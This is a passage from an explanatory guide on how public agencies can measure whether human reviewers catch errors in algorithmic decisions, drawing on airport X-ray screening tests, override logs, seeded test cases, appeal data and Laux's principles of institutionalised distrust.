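An agency can announce all of this without changing much. Lyu and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 1 per cent of UK public-sector organisations have fully put responsible AI into practice. They also cite critics who warn that ethics offices without real power over decisions can be only for show. The same can easily happen to a programme on "learning from error", because posters and a half-day workshop cost far less than lower caseloads or a delayed purchase.

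The agency's own records usually show when this has happened:

- The minutes of performance meetings still begin with closed cases, and mention overrides only when there were too many.
- Junior staff present every mistake at the case conferences, while the managers' published reversals concern room bookings and typing errors.
- Officials who overrode a right output go on "supportive retraining", but nobody who confirmed a wrong one does.
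- The list of warnings is full of entries marked "noted", with no change to the tool and no reason given.

Managers can misread a fall in the number of warnings, because staff may have stopped reporting faults. Suppose an office opens a channel for warnings about its tool in January and receives 40 by June. The system owner acts on two and marks the other 38 "noted". By autumn only three warnings arrive each month, and the office's annual report presents the fall as proof that the tool has improved. An outsider could check this by asking ten officials about the last fault they noticed and whether they reported it. If seven describe a fault that isn't among the recorded warnings, the tool has not improved as much as the office claims.

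Some managers will follow the new rules until something goes badly wrong. If a newspaper reports that a benefit was wrongly stopped, the head of the agency may want to suspend the official before anyone has reviewed the case. The agency can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that two people from outside the office will classify the error first, and that the head will say nothing about the official until they have finished. The agency can still apologise to the household and restore the payment the same day.

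## Checking that the review works

When staff raise fewer warnings about a tool, the tool may have improved or the staff may have given up. Most figures an agency keeps on human review are similarly ambiguous. Time per case and override rates cost almost nothing to collect, but they reveal little about whether the review works. An agency can learn more from blind second reviews, appeals and test cases with known errors, although these cost more. It needs several of these measures because each misses errors that another can find.

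### Time per case

An official who confirms a twelve-page file in nine seconds has not read it. A longer time doesn't prove that she read it, since she may have left the file open during a phone call.

The average time an official spends per case can conceal large differences between cases. An official who decides 60 cases in five hours averages five minutes on each. She may have given every case five minutes, or confirmed 40 in 20 seconds each and spent about 14 minutes on each of the other 20. The second pattern could be better if those 20 had missing data. The agency should therefore compare times for different kinds of case and record whether she opened the documents the decision depended on.

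It should also look at when the short reviews happen. European rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, because regulators worry that attention fades. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour. Their detection of threats declined during the session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. If the same is true of benefits officials, very short reviews late on a busy day are more worrying than the same number spread over a quiet week.

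### Override rates by office and by group

The Dutch data-protection authority (AP) recommends counting how often officials reject or change an output, but only as a starting point, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The advice is in the March 2025 draft of AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations that put people in charge of automated decisions. The Dutch government announced the finished guidelines that July in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

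Override rates for different groups of citizens can reveal unequal treatment that the overall rate hides. Suppose advisers override 8 per cent of low-support placements for native-born jobseekers and 3 per cent for immigrants. Advisers may be less willing to help immigrants, the tool may be more accurate for immigrants, or language problems may keep advisers from learning about immigrants' circumstances. To investigate, the office could take 100 accepted placements from each group, remove names and birthplaces, and ask other advisers to decide them again. If they would change four of the placements for native-born jobseekers and 12 of those for immigrants, the office is probably leaving more wrong placements uncorrected for immigrants.

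Data-protection law restricts the use of some of the data this requires, such as ethnic origin. An independent statistics office could link the records and return only totals. In the Netherlands, such checks can be a condition of using the tool. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter to the tax administration, the AP discusses public bodies that automatically select people by risk without a specific legal basis. It thinks such a body must have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and must check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.

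### Two reviewers who do not see each other's view

If two officials review the same case separately, their disagreements show where decisions depend on who happens to open the file. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading, though. Two officials who each override 5 per cent of outputs completely at random will still agree on 90.5 per cent of cases, because both usually accept. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

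κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

If the two officials agree on 95 per cent of cases, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47. Their agreement is only about halfway between the level expected by chance and perfect agreement.

Officials may often agree with each other and still be wrong, since colleagues with the same training often share the same assumptions. Some disagreement is legitimate if the law leaves room for judgement.

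To measure how much the algorithm influences decisions, the agency can have two officials decide the same cases and hide the algorithm's output from one of them. If officials who see the output reach the same result as the algorithm in 97 per cent of cases, and those who don't see it do so in 85 per cent, the output changes about 12 decisions in every 100. A panel can then examine the cases where the two officials differed to find out whether the algorithm's influence made those decisions better or worse.

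### Appeals and random samples

A successful appeal is better evidence of an error than a colleague's disagreement, because someone with authority has looked at the case again. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, 20 people appeal and eight win. Then 40 per cent of appeals succeeded and 0.8 per cent of decisions were overturned. But neither figure is the office's error rate, because people who win may have brought evidence that the reviewer could not have had, and many people with wrong decisions never appeal.

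The EDPS also suggests collecting complaints through easier routes, such as feedback forms and anonymous reports of suspected errors, and telling people what the agency changed as a result. These routes find errors that formal appeals miss, but like appeals, they depend on people noticing that something is wrong.

A random sample of closed cases does not depend on that. The EDPS recommends checking a larger share of the cases where risk is high or the system is unsure. That finds more errors for the same effort, but the agency must then weight the results:

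| Type of case | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Complete data | 9,000 | 90 | 3 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 190 | 23 | 500 |

An official who divided 23 by 190 would report an error rate of 12 per cent, but the best estimate is 5 per cent. The estimate for complete data is also very uncertain, because it is based on only three errors.

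### How airports test their screeners

None of these measures gives the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, because nobody has a full list of the wrong outputs. Airports have a similar problem. Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so a screener who never finds one may or may not be good at spotting them. People also miss rare objects more often than common ones.

Airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she checks the image of the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag. An archived page from the American airport security agency, TSA's *Threat Image Projection*, describes using the results to evaluate individual screeners and shape training.

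The largest study of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected threats were also more likely to find the real items. But their scores on the projected threats overstated how often they found real items. The average TIP score rose to about 90 per cent, while staff found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. Earlier research at another airport had found that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which may make them easier to spot.

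### Seeded test cases in a benefits office

A seeded test case applies the same idea to decisions about people. The agency places a case with a known wrong output in the reviewer's queue, checks whether she catches it, and never puts the decision into effect. The AP seems to have meant something similar when it included "mystery shopping" with deliberately wrong data or outputs in its draft advice.

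The AP's draft also describes two errors that a housing benefit office could use to check its reviews. In one, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary amount into a huge one, and the algorithm treats it as a sign of fraud. In the other, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and the algorithm draws the wrong conclusion. The office should add less obvious errors, preferably ones it has had to correct on appeal.

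A benefits office can't copy the airport's method exactly. Adding a false threat to a real bag delays the passenger by a few seconds, but a false output in a real household's file could stop its rent money if the software failed to remove it. It would also put inaccurate data in the household's record. The office should therefore invent the household, combining details from several closed cases so that nobody can recognise a former client. Before the first test, it must make sure the software cannot send a letter, change a payment or pass data to another agency.

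An official also cannot phone an invented household. If she tries, the software can reveal the test and record that she questioned the output. To test what she would have learned from the call, the office needs an actor to play the applicant, as in an airport's covert test. This takes far more time, so it is practical for only a few cases a year.

Officials should know that tests happen, but not when, and staff representatives should agree in advance how the agency may use the results. The tests also take time away from real citizens' cases. Fifty test cases at 20 minutes each take about 17 hours, and the office should count this time as ordinary work so that no official falls behind because of the tests.

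The office should also include cases where the algorithm's output is correct, as in the pass test for new reviewers, so that it can count harmful overrides. The airport in the study could not measure false alarms properly because its software recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of them for oversized liquids.

A catch rate on its own can mislead, because equally able officials can have very different catch rates. Researchers often measure ability as d′. They convert the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of right outputs overturned into standard normal units, then subtract the second from the first. An official who catches 60 per cent of wrong outputs and overturns 3 per cent of right ones has a d′ of about 2.1. An official who catches 80 per cent and overturns 10 per cent has about the same d′ but is readier to override. Buser prefers a variant of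 d′ for X-ray images, so a benefits office would do better to report the two percentages than to rely on one formula.

### How many test cases are enough

If officials catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.069, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Larger numbers narrow the range slowly:

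| Seeded errors | Caught | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30% to 90% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

A small office that runs ten tests a quarter learns almost nothing from one quarter. It can combine a year's results, or five similar offices can pool theirs to get 50 tests a quarter. Pooling results hides differences between offices, since an average catch rate of 60 per cent might include one office at 85 per cent and another at 35. Comparing offices requires many more tests, because if one catches 30 of 50 and another 36 of 50, the difference could easily be due to chance.

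### Why the results should not rank individuals

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, and European rules require extra training for those below a threshold. An agency tempted to do something similar with its reviewers would first face the problem of luck, because some officials will happen to get easier tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, recommends pooling data and using a large, representative set of threats before judging individuals.

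Buser and colleagues later worked out how much data this takes. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. On average, a screener needed 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when the number of tests changes by a factor k:

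new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

An employment adviser with 20 new cases a week handles about 900 a year. If 2 per cent of these are seeded tests, she sees 18 tests a year, which is 0.144 times 125. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.25, so three quarters of the differences between advisers' yearly scores would be due to luck. At the same rate, a housing benefit official with 60 cases a day would see about 264 tests a year, and the reliability would be 0.83. Both figures assume that officials differ in skill as much as the screeners did and that the tests are about as hard.

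The second problem is gaming, which more data does not solve. If a bonus depends on the score, officials will look for signs that a household is invented, such as an odd case number, and tell their colleagues. They will check suspected tests thoroughly and hurry through the rest, so the score will rise while real citizens get less attention. At the airport, scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. As more people scored near the maximum, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

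An agency can avoid most of this by showing each official her own results privately, right after the test, and giving managers only the results for the whole office. It should also replace the easiest test cases regularly. If the agency is worried about one official, it can have someone read a sample of her real decisions.

### From an override to a repair

Test cases measure how well officials catch errors, and the override log can show what those errors are. Each entry needs to include the tool's output, the official's decision, the fact that justified the change and a reason chosen from a short list, such as wrong data, a missing circumstance or a misapplied rule. The people who repair the tool don't need the official's name, so the log can hide it from them.

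An agency can compare the earlier trigger for an investigation, five overrides for the same reason in one week, with a higher one. Suppose advisers usually log two overrides a week because of a jobseeker's health, with the number varying by chance:

| Threshold in one week | False alarms at the usual rate | Average time to notice if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 overrides | Two or three a year | About 3 weeks |
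| 7 overrides | One every four years or so | About 9 weeks |

The lower threshold is better if an investigation takes an afternoon and a wrong placement costs someone a training course.

In the employment office, the route might start when seven advisers log health problems in the second week of March. The specialist unit pulls 40 recent placements of people whose notes mention an injury or illness, and finds 12 that look wrong. The system owner has 15 working days to reply, as she does for a warning. She agrees to add a health question, which the supplier can deliver in June. All seven advisers receive her reply, and another message when the question goes live.

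The unit then has to find earlier jobseekers whom the same fault affected and whose advisers did not override the algorithm, because a repair in June does not correct placements made in January. It also has to check in July whether health overrides have fallen, and read a few accepted placements to make sure that advisers haven't just stopped recording overrides.

### Laux's six principles

People who check reviewers can also become careless, or too close to the system they check. The EDPS presents a proposal by Laux, who borrows from democratic theory the idea of institutionalised distrust. Democracies hold elections and have courts because they assume that officials may fail or act in their own interest, and this gives citizens better grounds for trusting them. Laux applies the idea to human oversight through six principles. The examples and costs below are for the employment office:

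| Principle | What the office could do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish why it needs the tool and what it expects from it | Work and delay before launch |
| Periodic mandates | Replace auditors and members of the specialist unit after a fixed term | Loss of people who know the tool |
| Collective decision-making | Have several people decide cases that are hard to reverse | Staff time, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility |
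| Limited institutional competence | Let the unit investigate and suspend the tool, but not buy or run it | Slower repairs, because two units must agree |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let jobseekers challenge the placement and its review in court | Legal costs and more record-keeping |
| Transparency | Publish how review works, how well it performs and whether it relies on AI | Public criticism when results are poor |

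Frequent rotation brings newcomers into the unit but leaves them less time to use what they learn. If a new member needs six months to learn how the tool fails, that takes up a quarter of a two-year term but only an eighth of a four-year term. After four years, though, she may have grown used to faults that a newcomer would question. The office could set terms of three or four years and replace one member at a time.

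The principles have not been shown to improve decisions in a benefits office. Laux says they would not guarantee risk-free systems, and the EDPS cites a study suggesting that they may fail where an organisation's norms are biased. For example, if three people all believe that immigrants don't want training, they will not correct one another.

### What a second reviewer adds

The two-person rule, or four-eyes principle, is the most familiar form of collective decision-making. The EDPS describes a sequential version, in which a second official confirms or challenges the first official's decision, which suits cases with time for reflection. It also describes a parallel version, in which each official decides without seeing the other's view, so the first decision cannot influence the second.

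A second reviewer helps less than most people expect, and the benefit depends on what happens when the two disagree. Take Office A from the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and each reviewer catches 40 per cent of those and overturns 3 per cent of the right ones. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors left |
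|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 64 | 53 | 89 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 16 | 1 | 85 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 35 | 2 | 67 |

Adding a second reviewer doubles the office's work but leaves almost the same number of errors. Adding a third, who checks only about 100 of the 1,000 cases, clearly reduces errors. At 20 minutes per case, the second and third reviewers together add about 367 hours of work and remove 20 errors, or about 18 hours per error.

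That is probably too much except for decisions that are hard to reverse. The real gain will also be smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same errors. When they review in sequence, each may check less carefully because she relies on the other.

### What outsiders can learn

An external audit of VioGén established how often Spanish police officers followed the system's results, but outsiders can seldom find out how many errors reviewers catch. Public registers of algorithms are an obvious place to publish that number. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The entries give each system's name, users, developer, data sources and capabilities, but the paper found that the register obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate these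 systems.

The study covered the register, not the agencies, so some departments may measure their reviewers well without publishing the results. Publication would still be easier if agencies measured the same things. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard measures of how human oversight performs. Until they exist, an agency could publish one page a year with the share of cases that got a full check, override rates by group, the catch rate with its interval, successful appeals, and the faults it repaired.

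### When to stop relying on review

Before an agency sees the results, it should decide which results would make it stop relying on review. The clearest sign that it should stop is that officials correct hardly more errors than they introduce. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and officials catch 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturn 3 per cent of the right ones. In 1,000 cases they correct 30 errors and introduce 28 or 29. At 20 minutes per case, the review takes 333 hours and removes one or two errors. More test cases would show more precisely whether review helps slightly or harms slightly, but either way the officials' time would do more good elsewhere.

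Another warning sign is a catch rate that stays low after the agency has given officials better information, more time and further training. The agency should be equally concerned if the same reason stays at the top of the override log for a year, because then nobody is fixing the fault that causes those overrides.

Sometimes the agency cannot tell whether review works, because it never learns the outcomes and officials recognise every test. It should then stop presenting the review as a safeguard against errors.

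AP warns that a decision may still count legally as solely automated if assessors have no room to decide which information is relevant. An agency whose records show confirmations within seconds and no overrides, even of outputs it later reversed on appeal, should assume that its decisions count as solely automated. It then needs a legal ground for automated decisions and the required safeguards, or it has to suspend the tool.
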